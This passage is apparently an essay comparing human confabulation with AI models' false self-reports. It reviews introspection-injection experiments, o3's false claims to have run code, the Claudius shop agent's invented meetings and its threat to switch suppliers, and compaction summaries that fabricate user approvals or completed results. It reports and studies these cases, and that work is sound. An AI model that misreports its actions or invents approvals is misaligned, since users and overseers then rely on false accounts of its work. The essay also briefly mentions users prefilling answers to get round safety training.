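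5. The researcher asks the same question, and this time the model accepts "bread" as its own answer.

Lindsey found the pattern for "bread" by recording the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. The written conversation is identical in both runs, so the model should have given the same answer both times if it judged only from the text, based on whether "bread" was a likely response to the sentence.

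Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. The models apologised less often with the matching pattern added than with no pattern or the pattern for an unrelated word. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested. He also checked that the models could still copy out the original sentence, in case the injection had simply garbled what they read.

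In the most informative control, Lindsey added the pattern after the prefilled word, during the later question, and it did not have a similar effect. So having "bread" active while answering isn't enough to make a model claim the word. The concept has to be present before the word appears, as it would be if the model had been about to say it.

### How this resembles the split-brain experiments

Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), an article for general readers, reports that once the model had accepted the word "bread", it claimed to have been thinking of a short story in which the word came after the line about the crooked painting, though no such story existed. The model then seems to have backed away from this explanation because it was too strange, but in a second example it kept to a more plausible invented reason.

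As in the chicken claw experiment, the experimenter causes a response, hides the cause from the subject, and asks the subject to explain the response. The invented short story corresponds to the patient's explanation about the chicken shed.

Without the injected pattern, however, the model usually disowned the word, whereas P.S. accepted the shovel as his choice and most people in the choice-blindness experiment accepted the switched photographs. The model apparently has some record of what it was about to say and can compare the word on the page with it, so Lindsey had to falsify that record to get the model to accept the word.

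After the injection, the model therefore claims that it meant to say "bread" and gives a short story as the explanation. The claim is false, because the researcher wrote the word, but it depends on a real internal state. A representation of "bread" was present at the right time, and the answer changes without it. The short story has no such support and resembles a reason someone might invent for a meeting they never attended after reading a forged diary entry about it.

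Lindsey's standard for introspection includes the causal test of a grounded report. He requires that a model's description of its internal state be accurate, that it change if the state changes, and that the state's influence on the description not pass through the model's own output. The third condition excludes cases like that of L.B., who inferred that he was antisocial by watching his thumb. Lindsey also requires that the model represent the state as its own before reporting it, and he acknowledges that he has no direct evidence for this.

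He also suggests a modest mechanism, in which one part of the network compares the word that appeared with the model's earlier prediction of the next word. This would be useful for catching users who prefill answers to get round a model's safety training. If the mechanism is roughly right, the model can detect whether "bread" fitted its earlier activity but not what caused that activity, so it has to make up the explanation.

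### Noticing an injected concept

In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations and asked it directly whether it detected one. In one trial, he injected a pattern for text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting, and it reported the injection before its own text could have given it any evidence of one.

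At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's production models never claimed to detect a thought. The injections also didn't make the models more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making the models agreeable.

In one failed trial, injecting a pattern for "dust" led a model to report a tiny speck, as though it could see one. When Lindsey injected random patterns at high strength, the model reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials, naming words with no obvious connection to anything, such as "Pennsylvania". The model may also invent details in successful replies. In the capital-letters trial, it added that the thought stood out unnaturally, but Lindsey could verify only that it had detected the injection and roughly identified the concept.

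Later work gives clearer evidence that models can detect an injected concept than that they can identify it. When other researchers repeated the test on large open-weight models, the models detected injections but often guessed the wrong concept, most commonly "apple".

Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates with no false positives across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered in the assistant role it had learned in post-training, the stage after training on general text. They also found that removing the internal patterns involved in refusing requests improved detection by about 50%, and adding a trained pattern improved it by about 75%. A model's denial that it notices anything may therefore partly reflect a habit of such denials. Lindsey is also an author of this paper, so it is less independent of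 the original work than a replication elsewhere would be.

### Which internal states a model can report

Single experiments do not establish whether a model's reports draw on anything systematic inside it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal states that models can put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

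For each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary, the method estimates which direction of change in the activations makes the model more likely to produce it, now or later in the text. It averages these estimates over a thousand prompts to capture the model's general readiness to produce each word. The result is a list of words for any moment in the computation. Typically about 25 entries are active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

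These states affect what the model reports. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "soccer" appeared on the list just before it answered. When they replaced the "soccer" pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby".

They then split the full representation of each concept into the small part that their method picks out and the remainder, and used each in turn to try to replace the model's choice with another. Using the small part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for the remainder, even though the remainder carried about 93% of the variation.

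This strengthens the case that models sometimes give grounded reports, because it identifies states on which the reports depend. It also shows where reports and behaviour can come apart. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish that never named its language. The researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" and set several tasks:

| Task | Normal response | Response after the replacement |
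|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

After the replacement, the model identified the language as French but continued the passage in Spanish. Its report depended on a different internal state from the one that guided its writing. Surgery causes a similar separation in split-brain patients. The model's separation seems to be part of how it normally works, although an intervention was needed to make the two states disagree.

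Gurnee and colleagues found the same with line breaks. When the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, but no numbers appeared among the states it could report. When the researchers asked for the line width, numbers appeared and the model answered "46", so it can make such information reportable when asked. A correct answer about the width would still not show that the model knew how it had chosen the line break.

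This may help explain the addition result. When a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked out a longer sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate values 21 and 42 appeared in order before the answer, 49. A model might be able to report steps like these. The researchers had much less success replacing small number words than countries, and they offer two possible explanations. The model may handle small numbers outside the part of its computation that it can report, or their method may represent small numbers badly. If the first is right, the model may have been unable to report on the 6 and the 9 in the earlier sum, and the school method was its best available guess.

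A model that can report a state may still not report it honestly. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of debatable aims, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. Where it had a clear preference, they prefilled its answer with the opposite choice and let it continue. In 88% of cases it argued for the option it had rejected, and in 11% it ended its reply there. When the prefilled statement was factually wrong or misstated someone else's preference, the model argued for it only 3% of the time.

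Many participants in the 2012 study of moral opinions also defended the opposite of their original answers. In the model, however, the word "BUT" was prominent among its reportable states right after the prefilled choice, and much weaker when the prefill matched its preference. If this is a sign of conflict, the model's arguments are less like the chicken shed explanation than like the speech of a debater assigned a side they disagree with. The model was also in the middle of its reply, and language models mainly learn to continue in the same direction. In Lindsey's experiment, by contrast, the question came in a new turn and invited the model to disown the word.

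The same research gives little support to models' descriptions of their own experience. When the researchers suppressed the most active reportable states, the model's accounts of its stream of consciousness lost most of their language of feeling and became mechanical. Its descriptions of a person opening a letter from a long-lost friend changed in the same way. These states seem to help the model write about experience in general, so the result doesn't show that its accounts of itself describe anything it undergoes.

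Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic researchers studying Anthropic's models. The method finds only concepts that a single vocabulary entry can name, so it provides little evidence about whether a model could accurately report a complicated reason, such as why it chose one bug fix over another.

### Invented childhoods

All the reports so far concern something the model has just done, but models sometimes also invent a past. *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) studies conversations in which a model makes up a personal history to build rapport with a user, and calls this self-confabulation. In one example, a model told a user that it had once volunteered on a crisis line for young people. In other examples, models invented pets, a recent breakup or a working-class childhood with a particular mother.

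Chen's first attempt found almost no cases of a model inventing a personal past. Users in those conversations sought support from the model, which gave it little reason to talk about itself. Chen then used material in which a user shares a concrete experience and asks the model to respond in kind. With this material, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it replies, invented a past in 39% of its reasoning texts and 36% of its replies.

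Three comparisons narrow down the cause:

| Condition | Share of turns with an invented past |
|---|---|
| Material that invites reciprocity | 39% |
| The same with a plain assistant prompt | 22% |
| The same with an instruction that the model has no past | 1% |

An unrelated placebo instruction did not remove the inventions, so the model wasn't becoming more careful merely because it had an extra rule to follow. Role-play can't be the whole explanation either if the model still invents a childhood on more than a fifth of turns under the plain prompt, where it is an ordinary assistant with no instructions to play a companion.

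The user is still inviting the model to play along. Someone who says "this happened to me, has anything like it happened to you?" is asking for a story, and the training text is full of people who answer with one. The effect of a single instruction also suggests that the model invents experiences out of conversational habit. Chen's model stopped almost completely when told that it had no past, whereas confabulating patients are much harder to correct, so the model could evidently keep to that fact.

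Chen classes self-confabulation as deception in its own right, arguing that a model has no autobiography, so any past it claims must be fabricated. That is true of a claimed childhood, but a coding agent that reports repairing a file yesterday may be right. The similar rates in reasoning and replies also suggest that the model wasn't generally planning a lie in its reasoning and then telling it, although we can't tell from two averages what happened on any particular turn.

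These inventions resemble memory confabulations in content because they are personal, detailed and unremarkable. But CA's account of a sore throat probably came from her own childhood, while the model's account of a childhood can only come from other people's. There is also no evidence that the model relied on its inventions later.

Chen also doesn't name the reasoning model or give the number of turns behind the percentages, so it is hard to know how far they apply to other models. Chen used 19 pairs of simulated dialogues to test whether the inventions made users more dependent on the model. The Bayes factor was about 1.1, which means the results were almost equally likely with or without an effect.

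### Actions that o3 could not have taken

A model's claim to have had a childhood is often just small talk, but a false claim to have run a test may lead someone to rely on the result. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research organisation Transluce described conversations with an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model frequently claimed to have run Python code, although Transluce had given it no tool for doing so.

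A user asked the model for a large random prime number. The model supplied a number and described tests it had supposedly run to check that it was prime. When the user pointed out that it wasn't, the model attributed the error to a copying mistake. On another occasion, the model claimed to have done a calculation on its own MacBook Pro, outside the chat.

The copying mistake has the form of a secondary confabulation, like Henry's claim that his children were adopted. But it has several possible causes, and Transluce suggests more than one.

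One possible cause of o3's false claim to have run code is a habit from training. If o3 could always run code while it was learning, it may have learned to describe running code as part of answering well, and continued to do so when the tool was missing. In that respect, the claim would resemble a habits confabulation. Reward is another possible cause, because training that rewards a model for correct final answers doesn't necessarily penalise a false account of how it reached them, and a confident account may please whoever is judging.

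A third suggestion most resembles the interpreter. OpenAI's reasoning models normally lose the text of their earlier reasoning when a new turn begins. If a user then asks how the model reached its last answer, the model has access to the answer but not the reasoning, so it has to infer a method from the result, much as P.S. did when he saw his hand on the shovel. This could explain a false account of a calculation, but it doesn't explain the laptop, or why the model didn't say that it couldn't tell.

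Transluce found such claims more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its other models, which fits both the explanation based on reward and the one based on missing reasoning. None of these explanations has been tested with an experiment like Lindsey's injection, so the o3 case is good evidence that models invent actions but only weakly supports any account of why they do.

### The shopkeeper's meeting with security

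Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent that acted on things it had made up. The agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and managed a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It chose stock, set prices and wrote to customers and suppliers. It also kept notes, because the full history of the business would not fit in its context window. Employees of Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, did the physical work.

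On 31 March 2025, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius replied irritably and threatened to find another supplier. It then claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*.

The next morning, Claudius announced that it would deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or make deliveries. Claudius seemed alarmed and tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic security at which, according to Claudius, someone told it that it had been modified, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a real person. Neither the meeting nor the modification had happened.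 Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

Of these cases, the conversation with Sarah most resembles spontaneous memory confabulation. Apparently nobody had asked Claudius for a story about her, and it was ready to change suppliers over the dispute that followed. Like the retired psychiatrist, it behaved as though a false past and a false situation were real.

The meeting with security has more in common with the interpreter. Claudius's behaviour needed an explanation, and the invented meeting gave one that fitted the date, the emails and Claudius's claims to be human. But Claudius also invented a past event to support its reason, whereas P.S. only gave a false reason for something he had really done. This case therefore combines both kinds of confabulation.

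Role-play remains a serious alternative explanation. Anthropic said Claudius seemed to start playing a real human, and shopkeepers in the training text nearly always have bodies and can wear a blazer. Anthropic did not know what triggered the episode or why it ended, but noted that the set-up had misled Claudius in at least one way, by sending what it believed were emails through Slack. Only one such episode occurred, and nobody examined the model's activations during it.

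Whatever its cause, the false meeting affected what Claudius did next. Although the meeting never happened, it led the agent to a more accurate view of itself, as an AI that could not deliver snacks in person. The meeting was now in the notes, where the model could read it in a later call alongside records of the shop's real business.

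## How invented history enters a handoff summary and is passed on

Claudius's invented meeting with security got into the shop's notes. An invented event can get into a handoff summary the same way, and it can last because the model that writes the next summary relies partly on the previous one.

### One compaction step

Min and Chen describe the texts involved in compaction number *t* with four symbols:

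- *P* is the fixed prompt, which contains the system's instructions and the user's task. The program never compresses it.
- *M*ₜ₋₁ is the previous summary, which is empty at the first compaction.
- *H*ₜ is the history since the previous compaction.
- *R*ₜ is the most recent interaction, which the program keeps word for word.

A model call called the compressor takes all four as input and writes a new summary, *M*ₜ. The program then drops *M*ₜ₋₁ and *H*ₜ, and the agent continues from *P*, *M*ₜ and *R*ₜ. At the next compaction, *M*ₜ is the previous summary.

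In the payment example, *P* contains the user's request and *H*₁ contains the work on the patch. Neither contains an approval, but the compressor adds "I confirmed the fix with the user" to *M*₁. At the second compaction, the input includes *M*₁ but no longer includes *H*₁, so even a compressor that copied everything accurately would copy the false confirmation.

The agent also can't find the error by reading the summary more carefully. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on storing long agent histories, gives a short argument for this. If a compaction method *C* discards information, two different histories, *H* and *H*′, can produce the same summary, so that *C*(*H*) = *C*(*H*′). An agent that has only the summary can't tell which history produced it. The argument is about lost details, but it applies to added ones too. The same summary could follow from a history in which the user approved the repair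 or from one in which she was away. To find out which is true, the agent would have to look outside the summary, for example by asking her.

### Why the compressor reasons as well as records

A compressor that only recorded events would have fewer opportunities to invent them, but most systems also require it to reason. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from the official repositories and documentation of agent systems. Of these, 21 include instructions to report decisions or next steps. Eighteen cover the decisions made so far, and 17 cover the remaining work. Codex's prompt, for example, includes the line "What remains to be done (clear next steps)". Min and Chen left out Claude Code because Anthropic doesn't publish its prompt.

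These requests are sensible, since an agent that resumes halfway through a task needs to know what to do next. But no tool output contains the next step, so the compressor has to infer it.

In one test, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The compressor turned this into an instruction to send the friend "the comma-separated movie list". The agent then sent every title in the user's note, including some the friend hadn't asked for. The original wording was still in *P*, but the agent followed the summary.

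The developers of one agent, Hermes, evidently know about this problem. Their program introduces every summary with a notice to treat it "as background reference, NOT as active instructions". The notice may stop an agent from following an invented instruction, but it gives the agent no reason to doubt an invented event.

### How many entries have no source

Min and Chen measured how much of a summary the compressor adds in OpenClaw, a widely used agent system whose summaries have five fixed sections. They ran it with the model GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps. These runs produced 667 summaries.

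A second model, Jev, judged whether each entry contained information from a tool output or from the previous summary. An entry with neither source counted as unsupported:

| Section of the summary | Share unsupported | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Pending user asks | 86.1% | 1,384 |
| Open to-dos | 67.7% | 2,600 |
| Decisions | 21.0% | 4,270 |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% | 4,183 |
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% | 14,444 |
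| Whole summary | 17.9% | 26,881 |

Identifiers, such as file names and account numbers, make up more than half of the entries and nearly always have a source. To-dos and pending requests make up 15% of the entries but about 61% of the unsupported ones.

These percentages include more than invented history. Many unsupported entries are plans, and a plan to send a list doesn't claim that anything has happened. *P* also doesn't count as a source, so an entry that accurately repeats the user's request can be unsupported. OpenClaw's software puts the task at the top of the pending asks in every summary. Across 667 summaries, these copies would make up almost half of the entries in that section and could account for more than half of its roughly 1,190 unsupported ones.

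Jev also misses sources. In a sample of 300 decisions and to-dos, it marked as supported only 64.2% of the entries that annotators considered supported. Min and Chen therefore describe their percentages as upper bounds. But the bounds apply only to entries without a source as Min and Chen define it. They count the previous summary as a source, so an invented event can become "supported" when the compressor copies it from one summary to the next.

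The 21% figure for decisions is probably the most relevant to an agent's past, since a decision that nobody made would be an invented event. But the compressor may also be making some of these decisions as it writes, and the figures don't separate those from invented past decisions.

Unsupported entries are usually harmless. In the same sample, 90.6% of them were correct, compared with 92.2% of supported entries. "Correct" here means that following the entry would not break any of the benchmark's rules for success. A compressor can write an acceptable entry without grounds for it, just as the retired office worker happened to be right about yesterday.

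### Most unsupported entries are new each time

In Min and Chen's test, unsupported entries did not accumulate from one summary to the next. The test covered decisions and to-dos, which they call reasoning entries. The average number of unsupported reasoning entries was 4.3 in the first summary of a run, 3.9 in the second and 3.8 in later ones. Only 20.5% of them reappeared in the next summary.

If a summary has four such entries, about 0.8 of them (0.205 × 4) will carry over to the next summary. That summary also has about four, so roughly three of them must be new.

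This estimate could be too high or too low. Min and Chen matched entries by their wording, so they would count an old entry as new if the compressor had thoroughly rephrased it, which would make the estimate too high. But Jev may classify a carried-over entry as supported because it appears in the previous summary. If it always did, nearly all four would be new.

A few entries last much longer. Of the unsupported reasoning entries, 10.9% were still present two summaries after they first appeared, 5.3% after three and 4.5% after four. An entry that survives one rewriting seems to have roughly an even chance of surviving the next, since only about 4% would survive two if each rewriting removed four in five. Supported reasoning entries disappeared only a little more slowly, with 22.6% still present after one summary and 10.1% after three, so rewriting evidently removes old material in general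 and isn't much better at removing unsupported entries.

At least in OpenClaw, a sentence in a summary may not survive later compactions, because the compressor is instructed to remove stale details. But Min and Chen set the context window at only 4,096 tokens so that compaction would happen within each short task. A deployed agent with a much larger window may work from one summary for hours, and may act on a false entry before a later compaction can remove it.

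### Entries that led to failure

Of the 270 runs, 44 failed. Min and Chen set aside nine of these because the benchmark's own solution was faulty, comparing song lengths in seconds with workout lengths in minutes. They traced each of the other 35 back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the action carried out a specific entry in the summary:

| What was wrong | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
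| The entry changed the meaning of the task | 15 | The friend receives every movie title |
| The entry invented a result to report | 5 | After a refund, the agent submits a transaction number that nobody wanted |
| The entry contradicted a tool output | 3 | The summary gives $531.00 for a roommate, which doesn't match the recorded payments |
| Other | 6 | The entry presents a partial result as complete |

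Tool outputs supported four of the 29 entries and contradicted three. The other 22 had no support in any tool output. Invented history in the strict sense seems to explain only a few of the failures, mainly the three with contradicted entries. More often, the summary misrepresented what the user wanted.

The figure of 29 out of 35 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Summaries contain next steps, so many actions in successful runs presumably carry out summary entries too, and Min and Chen don't report how many. Nine of the 35 failures came from variants of a single task. Counting each failure pattern once per task type gives 15 out of 19, a similar proportion but a much smaller sample. Language models traced the failures, although two rounds of annotation agreed in every run about whether the action followed an entry.

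*Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking summaries, gives a clearer example of an invented past. An agent trying to answer a question had confirmed the name Tom Thumb. The summary replaced it with a fabricated name, so the agent searched for the wrong name and never recovered the original clues. In another case, an agent had finished editing one file and was supposed to leave a second one alone. The summary included an instruction to remove a function "from everywhere", and the agent broke the code by following it. These cases don't show how often such errors happen.

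### Removing entries without a source

The best evidence that unsupported entries cause failures comes from deleting them. Min and Chen call their method Source-Judged Compaction. It works as follows:

1. The compressor writes a summary in the usual way.
2. A program splits the summary into entries and searches the tool outputs for passages relevant to each one.
3. Jev receives the entries, these passages and the previous summary, and estimates the probability that each entry contains information from a source.
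4. The program deletes every entry with a probability below 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged.

The agent continues from the pruned summary, which also becomes the previous summary at the next compaction. A deleted invention therefore can't later serve as its own source.

They tested the method on further AppWorld tasks and on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work with documents, spreadsheets and email. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed in all three attempts:

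| Benchmark and model | Full history | Ordinary summary | Pruned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

The gains on AppWorld are 15 and 12 tasks out of 168. On OfficeBench they are five and two tasks out of 95. The gain of two could easily be chance, and in that setting the average success rate over single attempts fell by a percentage point.

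One task shows how removing a false entry from a summary can help. A user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log had a yes or no for each habit, so the agent should have changed the meditation answer to "no". The ordinary summary instead recorded a decision to leave meditation out. In two of three attempts with that summary, the agent deleted the meditation line and failed the task, while the third attempt succeeded. Without the false entry, all three attempts succeeded, so the entry apparently made the error more likely.

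Pruning also removes useful entries. In another task, it deleted a correct note that a message should go only to newly registered recipients, and MiniMax-M3 then failed in two of three attempts. The agent can often recover from this because the whole task remains in *P*. Recovery would be harder in a long conversation, where the user may give instructions and approvals along the way. Min and Chen acknowledge that the method would then have to count the user's messages as a source, which they haven't tested. In the payment example, the tested version would have deleted the false confirmation but might also have deleted a real one.

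The results also depended on the judge. When the compressor judged its own entries, the results were the best of all for GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld but worse than no pruning in the other three settings. Given the same requests five times, this self-judge changed its answer on 8.6% of entries, compared with 2.1% for Jev. This kind of check has to work on sentences the compressor has already written, whereas reality filtering happens before a memory becomes conscious.

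*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) gives reason to doubt that better compaction always matters. It compares five compaction methods using four frontier models on three benchmarks of long tasks. None consistently did better than letting the model summarise its own work, even when the program saved the full earlier context to a file. Ordinary summaries may be good enough for these tasks, or, as the title suggests, the benchmarks may be unusually tolerant of compaction.

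### Telling the compressor not to guess

A simpler remedy would be to forbid inference in the prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* for agents that search for answers. Their prompt tells the compressor not to make "assumptions, guesses, or inferences" beyond what the conversation explicitly contains, and to leave out anything uncertain.

One question was about a singer whose song adapts a classical piece. The agent guessed early that the piece was by Rachmaninoff, because Céline Dion's "All by Myself" draws on his music. The program compacted the history four times, and every summary included the "All by Myself" lead. The agent kept looking at Western pop singers until it reached its limit of 100 searches, then answered "None". The piece was an adagio attributed to Albinoni, and the singer was Majida El Roumi.

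The instruction didn't prevent this because the guess was already in the conversation. A compressor can follow a ban on new inferences and still copy ones the agent made earlier. The ban on uncertain information might make the problem worse if the compressor keeps a lead but drops the words that marked it as tentative.

Li and colleagues had more success by changing when compaction happens. In their method, the model compacts only when it judges that it has finished part of the task. On the same question, the agent corrected its identification of the composer before its only compaction, so the summary contained the right lead. They chose this example and two others because their method succeeded where regular compaction failed. The example therefore illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often it matters.

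### A script that never finished

The way a claim becomes more certain as it passes between sessions is easiest to follow in a case from July 2026. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) is a user's account of an incident in Claude Code:

1. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, started a script that was to send a series of queries to an outside service and save the results in a file.
2. The first two queries, A1 and A2, succeeded, and their results appeared in the terminal.
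3. The system stopped the script for taking too long, before it could save its results.
4. The compaction summary listed A1 and A2 as completed and included values from their results. It didn't mention that the system had stopped the script.
5. A new session, running on Claude Opus 4.6, started from this summary and treated the two results as confirmed.
6. The user repeated the claim in a separate chat with Claude, where the model accepted it as well.
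7. The user finally opened the file and found no successful results.

Two models and a person relied on the summary before anyone checked the file. Leaving out the exit code was enough for this to happen, even without an invented value in the summary. The exit code is a number that indicates how a program ended, and it would have shown that the script had been cut short.

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* calls the results fabricated, which is too strong. The output appeared in the terminal, the values in the summary came from it, and different output would presumably have led to different values. The summary had no basis, however, for implying that the results were final and saved. This is closer to misremembering than to confabulation, since the summary distorts a real event.

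The account of the file also needs checking. If the system stopped the script before it saved anything, the file should be empty or missing, but the user found 11 recorded attempts in it. All 11 had failed with error code 400, whereas A1 and A2 had returned code 200, which means success. The file may have come from a different run. If so, it can't show whether A1 and A2 succeeded, though nobody had confirmed that the script saved their results.

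All this comes from one user's report of one incident. The user describes the failure as reproducible and gives a procedure, but doesn't report repeating it. Three other failures from the same two days don't clearly involve a summary. One was a report that a database was working when its updates had silently failed for twenty days.

The suggested remedy is still sensible. The program could store each command's exit code with its output and mark the output as unconfirmed if the command failed. Similarly, database systems treat a transaction as complete only after writing a record of it to permanent storage.

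### Reflections on the wrong object

An agent can also write a false history without compaction. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studies Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes a short explanation, called a reflection, after each failed attempt and reads it before trying again. The agent receives the correct task on every attempt, so the reflection adds to the record rather than replacing it.

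The researchers examined existing logs in which GPT-3.5, a model from the early 2020s, carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. They measured the reflection repetition rate, which is the share of reflections after the first that have a text similarity of at least 0.85 to an earlier one. If an agent writes five reflections and three of the last four meet this threshold, the rate is 0.75. They call the agent's memory "frozen" when the rate is 0.5 or more.

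Fifty tasks required at least one reflection, and 16 of these had frozen memories. In those 16, none of the 121 reflections named the task's object. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The agent seems to have confabulated a task and kept repeating it, although it was given the correct one each time.

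The figure of 0 out of 121 is weaker evidence of fabrication than this example suggests. A reflection counts as confabulated if it fails to name the right object, so "I should have opened the cabinet first" would count even if it were true. The measure doesn't distinguish leaving an object out from inventing one, and a reflection that names the right object can still misdescribe what happened.

To find out whether the reflections did harm, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks again and wiped the memory before each attempt. On its first attempt, the agent solved two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts in the original logs. It did not solve any of the other 14 within ten attempts. Two out of 16 is a small number, but the stored reflections do seem to have hindered the agent on those two tasks.

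The comparison for the other 14 is confusing because the results table lists between two and 14 attempts to solve each of the 16 tasks in the original logs, with nine or fewer for 12 of them, but also lists none as solved within ten attempts. The attempts add up to exactly 121, as expected if the agent wrote a reflection after every failure and stopped when it succeeded. In that case, it originally solved ten tasks within ten attempts that it couldn't solve after the wipe, and memory may have helped more often than it hurt. It would also be odd for an agent to succeed after 14 reflections about the wrong object, so it's worth checking that the logs and task names match.

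The repair replaces the agent's own diagnosis with facts from the log. A program looks for actions that had no effect or that the agent kept repeating, and lists them in the prompt for the next reflection. The agent then named the right object in its reflections 86% of the time, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. It solved three of the 16 tasks. But the new prompt also includes the task, so the agent could have named the object just by copying it from there.

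GPT-4o-mini, a somewhat newer model, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without the repair, although it still solved only two of the 16 tasks. The finding about missing objects is therefore weak evidence about the models of 2026. The more lasting lesson may be that specific feedback leads to fewer frozen memories. In ALFWorld, where the agent learns only whether it passed or failed and has to guess why, 32% of memories were frozen. The share was 17% in a set of programming problems, where failed tests gave the agent specific errors.

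### Admitting a gap and acting on a default

Models don't always invent details to fill gaps in a summary. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 2,000 made-up facts about drugs and had it compress the list to about a thirty-seventh of its length. They asked it 20 questions about the original list. The model answered eight correctly and said it didn't have the information for the other 12.

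This is encouraging, but a model that invented one answer in ten would still have about a 12% chance of inventing none in 20 questions. The questions also asked for exact values, which makes a gap easy to notice.

The same model behaved differently when it had to continue a project. Zahn and Chana placed 20 unusual requirements in a long conversation, such as a limit of seven retries where three would be normal. After one compaction, 91% of the requirements remained, and after three only 46% did. The model then used ordinary defaults in place of the lost requirements and gave no sign that anything was missing. A direct question can expose a gap that would otherwise go unnoticed, as it did with A.R., the patient who correctly answered "I don't know" on a test but told her doctors about journeys she had never made.

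### When the agent explains its own summary

Asking an agent directly about compaction doesn't always help. In *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, Waites (2026) tested a new compaction program, and its logs confirmed that it had replaced the agent's context with a summary. When he asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction, it said no. It agreed that its context contained a summary and described the contents accurately. But when he asked how the summary had got there, it said the system had provided it at the start of the conversation as a "briefing or recap".

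The exchange resembles the chicken claw experiment, because the agent could see the result of a process, had no information about how it happened, and gave a plausible explanation. The explanation was partly right, since a program had put the summary there. Waites adds that in one sense the agent was right to say no, because compaction happens between its turns and there is nothing for it to experience.

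He then added one line to the agent's input giving the number of compactions so far, and the agent correctly answered that there had been one. This was a single demonstration, but it suggests that supplying a missing fact is enough to correct some false accounts. P.S. would presumably have explained the shovel differently if someone had told him about the snow.

A user of a commercial chat assistant reported the opposite error. According to the user, a search tool gave the assistant real citations, and the assistant used them properly. The software then summarised the conversation without recording where the citations had come from, and on the next turn the assistant said it had made them up. Nobody has verified this, and the user wrote the complaint with the assistant's help, so the diagnosis may itself be partly invented. But the error is plausible for any agent that treats its summary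 as complete. In the payment example, if the summary left out an approval the user had given, the agent might apologise to her for releasing the repair without permission.

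## What a self-narrative must get right to ground identity

An agent that apologises for a release its user approved has a wrong account of its own past, and so does the retired office worker who thinks he spent yesterday on the year-end inventory. Some philosophers think that self-narratives help to make people who they are. They accept that these narratives contain mistakes, but disagree about which mistakes matter. Marya Schechtman gives a fairly detailed answer, and most other positions are easiest to understand by comparison with hers.

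### Three claims about selves and stories

Someone who says that people are their stories could mean any of three things:

1. A self-narrative describes a self that would exist without it.
2. Nobody can be a person without having a self-narrative.
3. The content of a self-narrative makes someone the person they are.

Suppose a patient confabulates that he has an office job. If a self-narrative only describes a self, his story contains a mistake, like an error in a biography. If a person just needs to have some narrative, the false one may do as well as an accurate one. But if the narrative's content makes him who he is, he seems to acquire an office job merely by believing that he has one.

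In *Morality is nothing but a story we tell ourselves*, Schechtman separates the second claim from the third. She agrees that an account of the self has a serious problem if it makes self-deception impossible. She asks why a moral agent would need a narrative at all, then uses the answer to interpret the claim about content so that it doesn't imply people are whoever they say they are.

"Identity" is ambiguous too. Numerical identity means being the same individual, and it doesn't come in degrees. The philosopher Eric Olson argues that being a person in Locke's sense is more like being a homeowner, which an individual can become and later stop being. A baby who learns to reason isn't replaced by a new individual, and neither is an old woman who loses that ability to dementia.

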